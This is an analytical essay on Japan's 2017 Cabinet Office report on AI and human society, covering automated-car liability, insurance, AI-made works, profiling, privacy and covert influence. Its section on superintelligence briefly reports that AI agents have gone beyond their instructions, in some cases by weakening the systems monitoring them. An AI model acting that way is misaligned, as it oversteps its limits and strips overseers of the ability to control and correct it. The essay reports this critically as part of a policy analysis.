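# Japan's 2017 Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society

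## Why the report was written and how the board worked

The *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society* is a Japanese policy document of about twenty pages on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) that people already used in 2017 or could expect soon. A twelve-member advisory board wrote it for a minister in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy. The Cabinet Office's Japanese original, *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書*, is dated 24 March 2017. The board worked largely from imagined cases of people riding in automated cars, applying for loans or talking to chatbots. It asked what could go wrong for them and looked for questions that came up in more than one area of life.

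### The mandate and the members

The report came out of Japan's science policy. Japan plans its research spending five years at a time, and the 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016, set a government target of 26 trillion yen, or 1 per cent of gross domestic product. The plan also introduced Society 5.0, the government's name for the stage after hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The Cabinet Office's *懇談会設置の背景*, a set of slides on the board's background, defines Society 5.0 as a "human-centred" society that would join digital and physical systems closely enough to fit goods and services to each person's needs, without disparities of region, age, sex or language. This would allow the economy to grow while social problems were solved.

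The government acknowledged in the plan's sixth chapter that new technologies were increasingly forcing society to make ethical and legal decisions, and gave genetic diagnosis, regenerative medicine and AI as examples. It called for work on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of such technologies. It said the state should bring interested parties together and have scholars from the humanities and the sciences forecast benefits, costs and unintended uses before rules were made. In its annual strategy of 24 May 2016, the cabinet gave the AI part of this work to the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs. The board first met six days later.

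The board's mandate took the use of AI for granted. Its job was to help AI develop soundly, weighing benefits against risks. Yuko Harayama, the council member who chaired the board, explained this attitude at its fourth meeting. She said people tend to see such discussions as a brake on innovation, when innovation needs steering (minutes, Cabinet Office of Japan, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第４回）*, 2016). The board could therefore ask how to introduce AI well. It considered whether to use AI at all mainly as a question for individuals, who should remain free not to use it.

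Among Harayama's colleagues on the board, Shinya Ouchi, Fumio Shimpo and the practising lawyer Izumi Hayashi covered law. Noriyuki Yanagawa and Masazumi Wakatabe covered economics, and Shoko Suzuki covered education. Noriko Arai, Yutaka Matsuo and Kazuo Hashimoto had researched the technology. Arisa Ema approached it through ethics and the social sciences, and Toru Nishikawa ran an AI company, Preferred Networks. Eight ministries and government offices sent observers. The board met six times between 30 May 2016 and 20 January 2017, including one private meeting at which two companies presented their work.

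The board also sought outside opinion. A web questionnaire in July 2016 drew 110 submissions. On 13 October, members, outside experts and students held a workshop on the emerging issues, and from late November the Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, hosted small sessions two or three times a week. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, 83 per cent of the questionnaire's respondents were men, nearly all were in their thirties, forties or fifties, and more than half were company employees, researchers or engineers. The secretariat warned the board not to treat the answers as national opinion. Older people without internet access feature prominently in the board's stories but had little chance to comment on them.

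### From a field to a common issue

The procedure had six steps:

1. Choose a field of life. The board settled on mobility, manufacturing, personal services (including medicine and finance), and conversation and communication.
2. Describe in a paragraph what AI might do in that field in the near future.
3. Put six kinds of question to this picture: ethical, legal, economic, educational, social, and questions for research and development.
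4. Write scenes, short and mostly invented situations that make a question concrete.
5. Condense the material and enter it in a table, with one sheet for each kind of question and the four fields side by side.
6. Read across each sheet and restate in general form the questions that recur. The board called these common issues.

Members argued over this plan at a meeting on 5 July 2016, documented in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第二回）* (2016). Shimpo feared that focusing on single cases would obscure the broader issues and lead to needless regulation. Arai thought general discussion was more dangerous, because ministries would later take up fragments of it too narrowly, while concrete cases would show citizens and companies that the government had noticed a problem. The secretariat had chosen fields of activity rather than technologies as headings, because naming technologies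 would make the issues harder to picture. Ema made the same point about mobility, where she wanted to begin with why and how people wish to travel, and mentioned ride-sharing as an alternative to the self-driving car.

*共通する論点の抽出*, a Cabinet Office paper for the last meeting in January 2017, is the finished table. It covers nine applications, including factory robots, credit scoring, recommendation systems and dialogue agents. In earlier drafts, officials had put coloured frames around similar questions, and each colour led to an entry in the final column, which lists common issues. Harayama remarked that she would have liked an AI to do the condensing; the secretariat had done it by hand and might have missed things.

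No rule fixed what counted as similar, so the people who drew the frames decided the common issues by judgement. Members had already objected that a complete list was impossible, and the secretariat had replaced the word "universal" with "common". The procedure also favours widespread issues over serious ones. The Cabinet Office's *事例の検討*, a long case paper from the same month, includes a scene about fully autonomous weapons in which nobody feels guilt for a mistaken strike and so nothing restrains war, but the table has no entry for weapons.

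### The grandfather and the taxi

Ride-sharing went through every step of the board's process. In the Cabinet Office's picture of mobility, shared cars and rides help older people and residents of depopulated districts get about more easily, and their communities revive. Under the social questions, the board then doubted this promise, because people who felt uneasy with machines or lacked the skill to use them might stay away, leaving the benefit to the young and well-off, who could already travel easily. In a two-line scene, someone recommends ride-sharing to a grandfather in a depopulated district, but he has only ever used a voice telephone and has no idea how to book a ride on a smartphone. *事例別の検討について*, the Cabinet Office's case paper of July 2016, already contained this scene.

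This fails the standard of Society 5.0 on both age and region. The table replaces the grandfather's case with two general questions: whether a service that requires a smartphone or the internet excludes older people, and whether conventional taxis will become relatively expensive for those who depend on them. On the same sheet, under medicine, the board asked whether young, educated and wealthy people would use AI to prevent illness while others lost the chance. By comparing the entries, the board identified the AI divide, an inequality between people who can use AI and people who lack the skill, knowledge or money to do so.

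The Cabinet Office table still uses the taxi as the example for this common issue. A traveller lacks the knowledge to use ride-sharing, while ordinary taxis have disappeared or become expensive. The January heading used the word "consideration" for the divide and unequal social costs. The Cabinet Office heading in the final March report uses "dealing with" instead and adds discrimination.

The old man's trouble with a smartphone is a familiar problem that lessons or a simpler service might solve. The loss of the taxi is more interesting because it happens through the market. Other passengers move to ride-sharing, the taxi firm raises its fares or closes, and someone who never wanted anything to do with AI ends up worse off. Teaching that person about AI would not bring the taxi back. Arai raised a related doubt at the fifth meeting, according to the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第５回）議事録（案）*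 (2016). She said that businesses mostly sell AI to other businesses and consumers meet it inside a finished service, so a person's own AI literacy can change rather little.

Two other entries are relevant to the grandfather, but the board did not connect them with him. One economic concern is that ride-sharing will cost too much to run where few people live, which would leave him nothing to book. The picture of conversation and communication includes dialogue agents that make AI accessible to older people unfamiliar with computers, so a man who can use a voice telephone could order a car by speaking. The table groups similar problems, but it does not match problems in one field with remedies in another.

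### What the pictures could show

The pictures of the future were first presented as goals, but this changed while the board was at work. In the July 2016 paper, the Cabinet Office headed each picture "the society we aim for". The January 2017 paper used the heading "the near future AI brings". The change came by September, after members had objected that there might be more than one society worth aiming for. Harayama told the fourth meeting that the pictures showed what was not yet possible but had become realistic, rather than how things ought to be, and that they did not necessarily contain a value judgement.

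The text under the headings changed much less. For mobility, the secretariat dropped a reference to the end of traffic jams and a claim that ride-sharing would help everyone get about, but it kept the cheerful labels of safety and security, livelier communities and a stronger economy. What had been a list of goals became a forecast. Unlike a goal, which only states what people want, a forecast needs a probability, and the board gave none. It also gave no dates or alternative futures, such as one in which ride-sharing fails in the countryside and a subsidised bus is used instead.

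A picture like this can show what a benefit depends on (a smartphone, enough passengers, a taxi firm that survives) and who loses when one of those conditions fails. One coherent story can establish that a harm is possible, but a minister cannot learn from it how many people the harm will reach or whether it will pass before any remedy takes effect. Ema made a similar complaint about the draft in October 2016, saying that it described a final state and left out the confusion on the way there. Matsuo wanted the report to say that people decide what society becomes, and that technology does not change it by itself. The new heading, in which AI "brings" the future, suggested otherwise.

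### The near-future limit and the box on superintelligence

The mandate confined the board to technology that already existed or was likely to exist soon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, slides for a meeting with British researchers, Harayama (2016) summarized this limit as "Not science fiction!" It was never quite clear what counted as soon. At the second meeting, Ouchi said that one could foresee effects on employment five or six years ahead but hardly twenty. Arai was thinking of methods then at the research stage and was willing to look about thirty years ahead. Yanagawa thought it was much harder to predict whether society would adopt the technology than to predict the technology itself. At the fifth meeting, he still saw immediate questions about jobs mixed with remote ones about machines that govern people's feelings.

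Two American reports of 2016 had set similar limits, and the board cited both. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, by Peter Stone and sixteen colleagues, examined eight domains of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care and employment. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* followed four workshops and a public call for comments, and made recommendations to federal agencies. The Japanese board used the same time horizon and covered many of the same topics. Its distinctive contribution was the table, which let readers trace a general issue back to the cases behind it. Its work was weaker than the American reports on military use. At the fifth meeting, Ema said that other countries were debating technology with both civilian and military uses, and Harayama conceded that the board had not discussed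 it.

None of the three groups treated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as an urgent matter for policy. The Japanese board put the subject in a separate two-page box under the heading "Will AI surpass humans?". The argument that the Cabinet Office published there runs as follows:

- AI carries out only specific tasks.
- AI cannot set its own objectives.
- It is therefore very unlikely that AI will threaten humanity for decades to come.

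Even if both premises were true of AI in 2017, they do not by themselves support a conclusion about the following decades. For that, the board needed to assume that AI would remain narrow and without aims of its own throughout that period. The argument also omits harm from goals that people supply. A system can pursue a badly chosen goal, or a good goal by destructive means, without choosing its own goals.

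That last worry is central to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The box includes the institute's opposing view that the danger deserves to be taken seriously. Board members had already heard this view in September 2016, when Reiko Kanda of the Japanese research institute NIRA told them about a count of some 200 essays on thinking machines, most of them by people outside AI research. The largest group of writers expected AI to remain below human level and favoured pressing ahead. A smaller group, which included many people connected with the Future of Life Institute, expected human-level AI and urged caution. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Kanda commented that the majority view is a poor guide when a development may be irreversible, and that one then has to ask how to treat the minority's warning. The box describes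 the danger as unlikely, but that does not answer Kanda's point, because even a small chance of an irreversible loss can justify precautions.

The premise about specific tasks no longer holds. In 2016 the board expected dialogue systems to handle mainly set conversations within a limited range of knowledge. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems, translate and converse about almost anything. It can also work as an agent, completing long, multi-step jobs with little help.

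The board's premise that AI cannot set its own objectives still partly holds. People give agents their tasks, and companies decide what to train them for. But an agent given a broad task sets its own intermediate goals, and training can leave it with tendencies its developers did not intend. Developers have reported agents that went beyond their instructions, in some cases by weakening the systems that monitored them. Although such behaviour does not show that a machine has chosen its own final purpose, it does show that the limit the board described offers less protection than the board supposed.

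The conclusion may still be true for other reasons, and a forecast about decades cannot be fully disproved in less than ten years. But AI is no longer narrow enough to support the conclusion, so anyone defending it in 2026 will need another argument, perhaps based on the strength of human oversight or the limits on what such systems can do in the physical world.

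## Who decides, who is responsible for harm, and who owns what AI makes

The board's first ethical issue was the balance between human and AI decisions. In the January 2017 table, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that AI can make quick, accurate judgements that avoid some human biases, but advised people not to leave everything to it. The right balance would depend on the situation and the kind of decision, and the secretariat expected it to change as the technology improved. According to the minutes of the last meeting, published by the Cabinet Office, Harayama explained that the report meant for people and AI to share in the final judgement, rather than for AI to make whole decisions.

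At the same meeting Hashimoto said he was concerned about a system that acts on its own conclusions, learns from the results and exchanges knowledge with other systems, because it could then learn far faster than its designers had expected. He worried little about a program that turns data into a recommendation. AI agents now do some of what concerned him. Matsushita (2026), in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, describes a move from AI that people use to AI that they delegate to. The user sets a goal and sees only the result, which may be a completed purchase. The user sets the balance once, when choosing what to delegate, and has little say after that.

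### The boy and the utility pole

An emergency on the road leaves even less room for a balance. In the case paper from Japan's Cabinet Office, a driver in their sixties is going through a town in an automated car when a boy, apparently a teenager, runs out from behind a utility pole. The driver cannot react in time, and the car is too close to stop. It can brake hard and hit the boy, or swerve into a pole and injure the driver. The question is how its designers should have programmed it.

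In the table, the board asked whether to leave emergency decisions other than stopping to people. Here that would mean relying on a driver who is already too slow. People could take part in this decision only long before the trip, when someone sets the car's priorities. At that stage, they could also make a more useful decision that the scene leaves out, about how slowly a car should pass a pole that might hide a child.

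The board named the government, the developer and the person in charge of the vehicle as candidates for setting the priorities, but did not choose among them. It asked whether whoever set the priorities would also bear some responsibility. It also described a difficulty with leaving the choice to buyers. When a car must harm either its one driver or three pedestrians, many people favour a program that spares the pedestrians, but they tend to switch to one that protects the driver when they imagine buying the car themselves.

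People answer these questions from different positions. Someone judging a rule for the whole town could be any of the four people in the collision, so sparing the three pedestrians cuts that person's chance of being a victim from three in four to one in four. A buyer knows that he or she will be in the car, and would certainly be harmed in such a collision under the same rule. But if every buyer chooses separately, most cars will protect their occupants, and the buyers will encounter those cars as pedestrians.

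This is a good reason for a public rule. A manufacturer may favor the people inside the car because they are its customers, but a government also answers to pedestrians and can bind all manufacturers at once. A public rule could still backfire if it frightened people into keeping older, more dangerous cars. And if a manufacturer had to follow the government's priorities, it would be odd to blame the manufacturer for the result.

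### Is an unpredictable machine anyone's fault?

The board's argument about liability appears in the case paper and in an annex of members' remarks published by Japan's Cabinet Office. It has four steps:

1. Negligence requires that a person could have foreseen the harm and failed to take care to avoid it.
2. A learning system relies on statistics from past data, so its behaviour on unfamiliar data is hard to predict.
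3. Its developer therefore could not foresee a particular mistake on such data.
4. It is hard to hold the developer at fault, and liability law may need to change.

Unpredictable behaviour is a weak reason to call harm unforeseeable. A developer may know that some harmless object will make a car brake without knowing which one. The case paper describes a collision-prevention system that can miss plain white walls and mirrors and can stop for toll-gate bars or thick fog. Drivers who know about these errors switch the system on and off. Once developers know of a class of error, a court can ask whether they tested for it, limited the damage it could do and warned users.

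Victims also have claims that do not depend on negligence. In *自動運転と過失責任の法制* (2020), slides for a legal seminar at Japan's Software Information Center, Shigemura, Fujita and Nagashima explain that the Product Liability Act, in force since 1995, makes a manufacturer liable for injury or damage caused by a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it should ordinarily have, whether because of its manufacture, design or warnings. Software alone does not count as a product under the Act, but software built into a car does.

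Foreseeability can still matter under the Act, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at delivery did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A single mistake may also not count as a defect if the car is otherwise as safe as people can reasonably expect.

For road injuries, a 1955 statute helps victims more. It makes a car's "operator" liable for death or injury. The operator is whoever controls the car's use and benefits from it, usually the owner. The operator avoids liability only by proving three things: that the operator and driver took proper care, that the victim or another person was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. The victim need not prove that anyone was negligent, so the board's argument starts from the wrong rule for people hurt on the road.

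In the snack bag scene, a driver-assistance system mistakes a new product's packaging for a child and brakes the car suddenly, and another car runs into it from behind. Shigemura and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which glare from a truck's load bed triggers the brakes. The driver has no time to prevent the collision and is not careless. Such braking would normally count as a defect or malfunction, though perhaps not if the system was avoiding another accident. An injured person could therefore claim from the operator, whose insurer could pursue the manufacturer. If the crash only dents a bumper, the 1955 statute does not apply, and the board's worry about negligence applies more strongly.

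Another car, in driver-assistance mode on an expressway, enters a road that has just been closed for construction and crashes. The map does not yet show the closure. The board asked whether the map provider, the system manager or the operator was responsible. The accident results from an outdated map, not from learning from unfamiliar data, and any developer can foresee that maps will lag behind changes to the road. A transport ministry study group concluded in 2018 that an automated car should stay safe when outside data are wrong or communications fail, and that one that cannot may have a structural defect. The victim can then recover damages without waiting for the companies to settle who supplied what.

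The case of the powered suit is harder. The suit estimates its wearer's intended movements from electrical signals in the muscles, makes a movement the wearer did not intend, and kills a co-worker. The board asked whether the law could treat the muscle signal as the wearer's will and the wearer as the offender. The law should not do this, because a twitch or a flinch also produces muscle signals, and the software may misread any of them. The wearer would then have to answer for the software's errors.

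The wearer could still be negligent, for instance by ignoring a known fault. The family would probably have a better claim against the manufacturer, for making a suit that can deliver lethal force on a doubtful reading, or against the employer, for unsafe working conditions. But the 1955 statute does not cover factory equipment, so the family would have to prove a defect or negligence, and the manufacturer may hold the only useful records.

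Ouchi framed the problem better at the last meeting, when he suggested asking what a person must have done to be responsible. Nobody intended the accident in any of these scenes, but in each one somebody had done something relevant, such as choosing a braking threshold, trusting an outdated map or setting the force of a motor.

### Responsibility by level

The board proposed dividing responsibility according to how much of the task a machine performs, and insuring the uncertain risk that remained. It hoped this would also keep companies from abandoning useful products for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. The final March 2017 report from Japan's Cabinet Office keeps both proposals in a heading, along with the need to consider the risks of using AI and of not using it. The heading still begins with accidents, although Shimpo had objected that this would suggest AI was bound to cause them.

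The January paper mentions levels 0 to 4 without naming a scale. An older American scale had the same range, and its level 4 meant a car that could drive itself without a human driver, according to Intelligent Automation Network's *Autonomous vehicle technology*. Japan now uses the six levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body:

| Level | What the system does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
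| 0 | Performs no continuous driving task | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, in limited conditions | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, in limited conditions | The driver, who must supervise |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | The system, until it asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving and deals with its own failures, in limited conditions | The system |
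| 5 | Does the same in all conditions | The system |

As the level of automation rises, a driver who looks away is less likely to count as careless, and a system failure is more likely to count as a defect. At the lower levels, the driver is still the most likely to be held responsible. In 2018 a driver fell asleep while using Tesla's driver assistance, which is near the bottom of this scale. The car accelerated into a motorcycle that had stopped after an earlier accident, and one person died. The defence blamed the system. In March 2020 the Yokohama District Court found it unclear whether the system had failed or reached its limits, but convicted the driver for not stopping when sleepy and imposed a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years.

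In another of the board's scenes, a level 3 car changes lanes to avoid a pedestrian, and a truck that cannot stop hits it from behind and kills the car's driver. The level establishes that the system was driving, but not whether the manoeuvre was defective. Most AI has no agreed levels. In another scene, someone buys a text generator from one company, feeds it data from another, posts the result unchanged and faces a claim for defamation. Here the decision to publish seems a better guide to responsibility than the degree of automation.

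Japanese law in 2026 still relies on the older liability rules. Amendments in force since April 2020 allow level 3 driving, require a device that records the system's operation, and let drivers look at a phone if they can respond at once to a request to take over. Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has also allowed driverless level 4 services with a permit from the prefectural public safety commission. Someone must supervise these vehicles, often remotely. The board's case paper had already mentioned this arrangement.

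The operator's civil liability continues at these levels, and Japan has no separate liability statute for AI. Criminal law is less settled because it still requires fault. The lawyer Yuka Nakagawa pointed out in *自動運転をめぐる法的責任* (2019) that from level 3 upwards, drivers will not be criminally liable for some accidents. Prosecutors could pursue the manufacturer's staff instead, but they would have to identify a careless individual among the many people who built the system.

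### What the saved lives do not pay for

Even as automated driving makes roads safer, it will harm some people, and insurance matters most for them. In *自動運転の開発、普及促進を支える法制度整備の動向* (2018), the transport ministry official Yutaka Kobayashi attributed 97 per cent of Japan's fatal road accidents in 2016 to drivers' violations. Although automation will not prevent all of these accidents and will introduce errors of its own, it could prevent many of them.

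Suppose that 100 people a year die on a region's roads, and that automated cars reduce this to 40. The 40 may not all be among the original 100. Perhaps 30 would have died anyway, while the other ten die from errors that no human driver would have made. Automation has then saved 70 people and killed ten others, a net gain of 60 lives.

That gain is a strong reason to allow the cars, but it gives the families of the ten nothing, because the benefit went to other people. The board made this point without numbers, saying that the weight of one death stays the same when the total falls and that people may find such a death hard to accept. Compensating the families need not stop the technology. If each of the ten families received 100 million yen and the region had 500,000 cars, the cost would be 2,000 yen per car per year.

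Harm from not using AI should be weighed too. If a hospital rejects a reliable diagnostic program, a patient may go home with an undetected tumour. One member compared such cases with the now-routine HIV testing of blood for transfusions, and thought people might become liable for failing to use modern technology. Such a claim would be difficult to prove, since the patient would have to show that the program would have found the tumour and that treatment would have helped.

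Such a duty also conflicts with the board's view that nobody should have to use AI, unless it applies only to professionals. A doctor owes patients competent care, whereas someone who refuses AI for their own purposes mostly bears the risk alone. Drivers are somewhere in between. The board asked whether the law could limit people with dementia to cars with driver assistance, and the danger to others makes that compulsion easier to justify.

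### Who pays the premium

For ride-sharing, the board listed three possible payers: the company running the service (even if it only matches riders with cars), the car's owner, or the passenger, trip by trip. For automated cars, the 2018 study group compared three arrangements. The operator could stay liable to the victim, with the operator's insurer recovering money from the manufacturer when the system was to blame. Manufacturers could pay part of the compulsory insurance premium in advance. Or the law could make manufacturers liable without fault for accidents that happened while the system was driving.

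The group chose to keep the operator liable, largely because victims would be paid quickly under rules that already worked. It thought no-fault liability might burden manufacturers indefinitely and asked why cars should face it when other automated products did not. The choice is sensible for victims, but manufacturers will pay for their mistakes only if insurers recover the money from them. To do so, insurers need the driving records and the expertise to read them.

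If a hacked car harms someone and its owner is not liable, a government compensation scheme pays the victim, unless the owner neglected necessary security measures. In April 2024, a Digital Agency group on social rules for automated cars also invited an association of bereaved families and a Honda engineer to speak, as デジタル庁's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第5回)議事録* (2024) records.

Outside road accidents, a claim may pass through several companies. *AIの普及を支援する保険の機能* (2020), a set of slides published by Japan's communications ministry, gives the example of a care-home robot that injures a resident. The company that sold the robot owes damages, then seeks repayment from the company that developed its AI. Both companies might want insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers making insurance compulsory for AI developers or for the companies that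 deploy their systems, as it is for drivers, and linking premiums to safety standards. Compulsory insurance would help victims when the company that owes them damages can't pay. Premiums would encourage companies to take care only if insurers could tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

Better prediction could weaken insurance as well as improve it. Suppose one driver in a group of 100 will cause 10 million yen of damage next year. If nobody knows which, each can pay 100,000 yen and be covered. If AI identifies the driver in advance, the other 99 have no reason to join, and that driver faces a premium of 10 million yen. The board feared the same effect on health insurance. This is a reason to regulate insurance, but insurance need not disappear, because real forecasts are much less exact and a government can require everyone to join or forbid insurers to use certain data.

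Automation could also make the driver's age and record less useful for setting premiums. The design of the system would matter more, and thousands of cars may share it. In one of the board's scenarios, hackers disable driver assistance in every connected car of the same type and cause crashes in many places at once. Insurers can plan for a steady number of unrelated accidents, but a single fault that affects a whole fleet on the same day could exhaust an insurer's reserves.

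### Paintings, labels and rights

The board first considered the value of works made by AI. In one example, a research team trains a system on a famous artist's paintings and produces a new one in the same style. In another, a system makes pottery or bonsai of a kind that once took a person years to master. The January table separates usefulness, originality and artistic merit, which helps because a machine-made bowl can be as useful as any other while its buyer still misses the potter's skill. The board proposed no formula for judging value, but wanted people with different values to discuss the matter. It suggested that work made jointly by people and AI might become the basis of new values.

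Labels on AI-made work would let buyers apply whichever standard they prefer. In one scene, a reader relies on a website that summarizes current issues, apparently through open discussion and editing by many people. A rumour then spreads that an advertising-funded company generates the articles with an algorithm. The articles still seem good, but the reader no longer knows whether to trust the site. A label would tell the reader that the supposed discussion never took place, though not whether the articles were true.

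A simple label works less well when a person uses AI for only part of a job. The board therefore suggested technology for embedding information about how much AI had contributed, and for telling an original from a copy. A percentage would be hard to define, though, for example when a painter uses AI only to choose the composition and then spends weeks on the canvas. Stating what AI did would be more informative.

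Ownership is harder because the developer of the algorithm, the supplier of training data, the provider of the service and the person who makes the work all contribute. Members assumed that a person who used AI as a tool would have rights in the result, and that nobody would have rights in a work AI produced with little human involvement, but they admitted that the two kinds of work would be difficult to tell apart. They also asked whether developers should be paid for such works, and for how long.

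In the January draft, the board considered contracts and guidelines instead of exclusive rights. It wanted to encourage the development and use of AI while giving each contributor a suitable reward. Contracts can divide income differently for each project. Exclusive rights would be less flexible, and could let someone generate millions of pictures and then demand payment from anyone who made a similar one.

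Contracts can divide money among partners, but they do little to protect against outsiders or to help people who never had a chance to negotiate. In one of the board's own scenarios, someone uses a publicly available algorithm to make many landscape pictures and posts them online, and a stranger starts selling them. Neither the stranger nor the artists whose work may have trained the algorithm have signed a contract.

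Japanese copyright law in 2026 largely follows the distinction the members assumed. The Copyright Act protects creative expressions of thoughts or feelings, so a work needs a human creative contribution to qualify. Under March 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, detailed creative instructions can count towards this contribution, but making many attempts is not enough by itself. A person who substantially reworks an AI-made picture can have rights in the changes. The Intellectual Property High Court took a similar position on patents in January 2025, when it held that only a human can be an inventor. The Copyright Act does not require anyone to label AI-made works.

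Since 2019, the Act has generally allowed people to copy works without permission for data analysis, including AI training, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Someone who publishes an output that resembles an existing work and derives from it can still infringe copyright. The economy ministry issued model guidance on AI and data contracts in 2018, which fits the board's preference, but the board was not the only body considering such questions. The government's intellectual property office already had its own committee on them and presented its work at the board's last meeting.

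Whether copyright protects the landscape pictures depends on how the person made them. If they entered a short request and let the program run, there is probably no copyright to enforce against the stranger. Writing the program does not by itself give the developer a copyright in the pictures either.

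## Profiling, hidden influence, work and education

AI also profiles people, usually without their involvement. Profiling means inferring traits such as health, creditworthiness or political opinions from data. At the last meeting, Shimpo called profiling the most important privacy question ahead and asked for the report to address it, according to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office.

### Data given and traits inferred

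In one scene in the case paper from Japan's Cabinet Office, a credit card holder gives a company records of movements and convenience-store purchases in exchange for points, then learns that someone is using them to estimate the holder's politics. The board asked whether an inferred trait is private if the company obtained the original data fairly, and whether the profile belongs to the person or the company.

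People who agree to share their purchases have hardly agreed to what a company infers from them, because hardly anyone can foresee what a shopping list will reveal once it is compared with thousands of others. Relatives may not have agreed to anything. In the annex of members' remarks from Japan's Cabinet Office, one member noted that a person's medical and financial data can also reveal the health and wealth of close family.

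Japanese law gives extra protection to sensitive facts such as a person's creed or medical history. But the data protection regulator's November 2016 guidance excluded records of buying or borrowing religious books because they only hint at a creed. The extra protection therefore did not cover the card holder's concern.

In another scene, an employee who feels badly treated at work discovers that the reason is a profile describing them as unfit for management and poor at handling heavy responsibility. This is a prediction, not a fact that anyone supplied, and it can be wrong even if all the data behind it are correct.

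Suppose 10 of a company's 100 employees would fail as managers and the other 90 would do well, and the profiling system classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It flags eight of the 10 as likely to fail, but also 18 of the 90. More than two thirds of the people it flags are good candidates. If the company never promotes them, it never discovers the mistake. A right to correct the data would not help a good candidate who has been flagged. That employee needs to know that the company made the inference and to have a way to disprove it, such as a trial period in charge of a small team.

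A profile could be fairer than the hunch of a human boss, who also judges people on thin evidence. But an error in profiling software can recur at every firm that buys it, whereas a bad boss affects one department.

### The patient who may not want to know

The employee suffers because the company keeps the inference secret, whereas a patient may suffer from being told. AI can estimate the risk of an illness from genes and daily habits before any symptoms appear, and the board feared that very accurate predictions would leave people with less hope and less willingness to take chances. It wanted to reconsider the patient's rights to know and not to know, and the doctor's duty to tell.

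A rule that companies and doctors must tell people everything they infer would help employees but could harm patients. A right to see inferences on request suits both. Doctors have to ask patients before the test whether they want to know the result, because asking only after finding something bad would reveal that there is bad news. The case for telling patients is stronger when they can act on the news, for example through regular screening for a cancer that doctors can treat early.

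The board also considered genetic tests sold directly to consumers. As these became more accurate, customers might be able to work out a diagnosis that by law only a doctor may make. Automatically withholding such results would protect customers who prefer not to know but frustrate those who bought the test to find out. It would be better to let customers choose beforehand whether to receive such results.

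A patient who declines to hear a prediction may still learn it from a sister's test result or a sudden rise in an insurance premium. Protecting the right not to know therefore also requires limits on what insurers and employers may do with predictions. The board asked whether estimates of susceptibility to illness would lead to discrimination, but listed this as a separate question.

### Privacy and useful data

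In the January 2017 table, Japan's Cabinet Office said there is generally a trade-off between convenience and protecting personal information, because AI becomes more useful with more data. The board wanted laws, contracts and guidelines that would allow both without discouraging companies from useful projects.

Members used two examples to show how sharing too little data can do harm. After the earthquake of March 2011, Honda collected data from car navigation systems and worked with Google to show which roads were passable, which helped the recovery. But many schools had stopped compiling class lists to protect personal data, so they had no working telephone chain for emergencies.

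The board often favoured letting people choose how much to reveal, but individual choice is hard to offer in its scene about a crowded shopping street with a bag-snatching problem. After giving wide notice, the shopkeepers install cameras that can recognise people they have filmed before and detect suspicious behaviour. Thefts fall sharply, but a few customers object to being filmed. The cameras cannot easily exempt these customers, because they would have to recognise them first. The shopkeepers have to choose one policy for everybody, though they could make it less intrusive by deleting the images after a few days.

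The board asked whether people who choose to withhold personal data would be refused credit or given an unfairly low score. This could happen even if lenders mean no harm. Applicants with excellent records have a reason to share them, so lenders start to suspect those who do not. Applicants with fairly good records then share theirs to avoid suspicion, and eventually lenders assume that anyone who withholds a record has a bad one. Banning the use of certain data in credit decisions would protect people better than asking for their consent, and the board did ask whether such special limits were needed.

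Some members pointed out that people who don't know a system exists cannot opt out of it, so its designers should think carefully about the default setting. According to a summary in University Journal Online, the board's final report called legislation indispensable for combining the convenience of AI with privacy protection. Shimpo had told the last meeting that Japanese law did not yet contain a right to move one's data between services or a "right to be forgotten".

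### "Chance" meetings

The board was especially concerned about AI that influences people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour without their knowledge. Someone who follows a recommendation may think the choice was entirely their own. The board also asked what "optimal" means in a recommendation system, since the best suggestion for the company may not be the best for the customer.

Matsuo and Hashimoto objected that advertising already raises the same problem. The Cabinet Office's final report replied that AI can fit the message to the individual. This is a real difference, because any of the thousands of people who see a station poster can complain that it is misleading, while a personal message may have only one reader. The system can also keep changing a personal message until it works.

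Still, a message tailored to someone may not have much effect. The case paper mentions an experiment in which a social media company's researchers changed the order of posts for nearly 700,000 users and altered the emotional tone of what those users wrote. The change in tone was very small. Even a tiny average effect could matter in a close election, and the board listed voter manipulation among its concerns.

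The board's best example is a dating service that uses AI to arrange for two customers to meet in memorable circumstances, apparently by chance. This makes them more likely to start a relationship. The service doesn't tell either of them that it arranged the meeting, in order to keep the success rate high.

The practice is wrong because the service gives both people a false belief about something many couples care about, even though both wanted an introduction and may be well suited. It could have told all its customers when they signed up that it sometimes arranges meetings without announcing them. The meeting would still be a surprise, and anyone who disliked the idea could refuse. If the service stays silent because it expects people to refuse, that expectation is a good reason to tell them.

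Disclosure is less useful against someone who intends harm. The board imagined extremists building a chatbot to recruit people. Its purpose might emerge only after a long conversation, so the chatbot would be much harder for an inspector to detect than an extremist website.

### In love with a chatbot

In another scene, someone falls in love with a smartphone chatbot and talks to it every day. Board members had in mind a man in a documentary by the Japanese broadcaster NHK who had fallen in love with Xiaoice, a Chinese-language chatbot. Labeling the chatbot as AI would not change much, since the user already knows. The board thought chatbots might relieve mild depression, but might also cause dependence, and grief if they stopped working.

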